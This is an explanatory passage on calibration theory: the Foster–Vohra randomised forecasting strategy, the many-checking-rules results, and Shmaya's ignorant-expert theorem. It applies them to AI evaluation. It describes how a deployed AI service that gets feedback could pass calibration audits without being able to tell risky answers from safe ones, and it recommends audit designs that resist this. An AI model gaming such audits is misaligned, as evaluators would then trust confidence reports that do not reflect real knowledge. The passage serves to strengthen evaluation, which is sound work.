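Liu and colleagues show how optimisation can create errors that cancel out. In their example, an input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and x. For each input, the system must state a value that the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below. The correct value is 0.9x, which averages 0.45. If the developer rewards low values and requires only 90% coverage across all inputs pooled together, the best strategy is to state x when x is at most 0.9 and zero otherwise. These values average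 only 0.405. They pass the pooled check because coverage is 100% for nine-tenths of inputs and zero for the rest, which makes 90% overall.

Adding more checks does not certify a forecaster's stated confidence when the forecaster learns each outcome before making its next forecast. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that such a forecaster can achieve calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the process that generates the outcomes. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the setting as a contest with an adversary who sees everything the forecaster does except its randomisation.

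Randomisation is essential to the original result. If the adversary could see each forecast before choosing the outcome, it could make the event happen after every forecast below 50% and prevent it after every other forecast. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

One successful strategy uses a fixed list of forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20%, up to 100%. If some forecast on the list has matched its record so far to within rounding, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbours, say 60% and 70%, where the event has happened too often after the lower forecast and too seldom after the higher one. Such a pair exists because an event can't happen too seldom after a forecast of 0%, or too often after one of 100%.

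Suppose the event has happened 3 times too often after a forecast of "60%" and 6 times too seldom after "70%". The forecaster picks between the two at random, saying 60% with probability ⅔ and 70% with probability ⅓, so that ⅔ × 3 = ⅓ × 6. If the event then happens, the record gets worse if the forecast was 60% and better if it was 70%. If the event does not happen, the reverse is true. With these probabilities the expected effects cancel, apart from rounding, whatever the adversary does. Over time the errors become small relative to the number of forecasts.

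Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, extended the result to separate checks on chosen subsets, such as odd days, even days, or all days after a certain event. Given any countable list of such subsets, a forecasting scheme can match forecasts to outcomes in every one, whatever the data. The list could in principle include the subsets chosen by every selection rule a computer program can express. Shmaya later proved that an ignorant expert can match a true expert's performance on essentially any test of one forecaster's record, not just calibration tests.

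The strategy in these theorems requires a long sequence of forecasts, feedback after each one, and advance knowledge of the subsets, so the theorems do not show that every system can pass an audit this way. A language model that answers a fixed batch of questions before anyone grades them cannot use the strategy. A deployed service that adjusts its confidence every week in response to graded answers comes much closer to meeting these conditions.

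Such a service may be calibrated on the listed subsets, and that is enough for a user who needs only those averages. But its record isn't evidence that it can distinguish safe answers from risky ones, or that its confidence will be calibrated on other kinds of cases.

An evaluator can make it harder to fit a system to the test by grading cases the developer has never seen and withholding the answers until the system has responded to all of them, so that there is no feedback during the test. Keeping groups undisclosed also helps, because a developer can correct errors only in groups they know or guess. Once the evaluator publishes the results for a group, later versions may fit it, so each new audit needs some new groups as well as new questions.

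Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, penalize a forecaster's lack of knowledge. Lee and colleagues note that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true distribution. In a town where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who has noticed the pattern scores zero.

The comparison can require few graded answers. A rival system that states 95% on easy questions and 65% on hard ones avoids the grouping loss of 0.0225 in Example A's Brier score. If both systems answer the same questions equally well, about 190 graded answers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evaluator doesn't have to know which questions are hard, but the rival's stated confidence must distinguish them from the easy ones. If it doesn't, the two systems will tie and the comparison won't reveal the fault.
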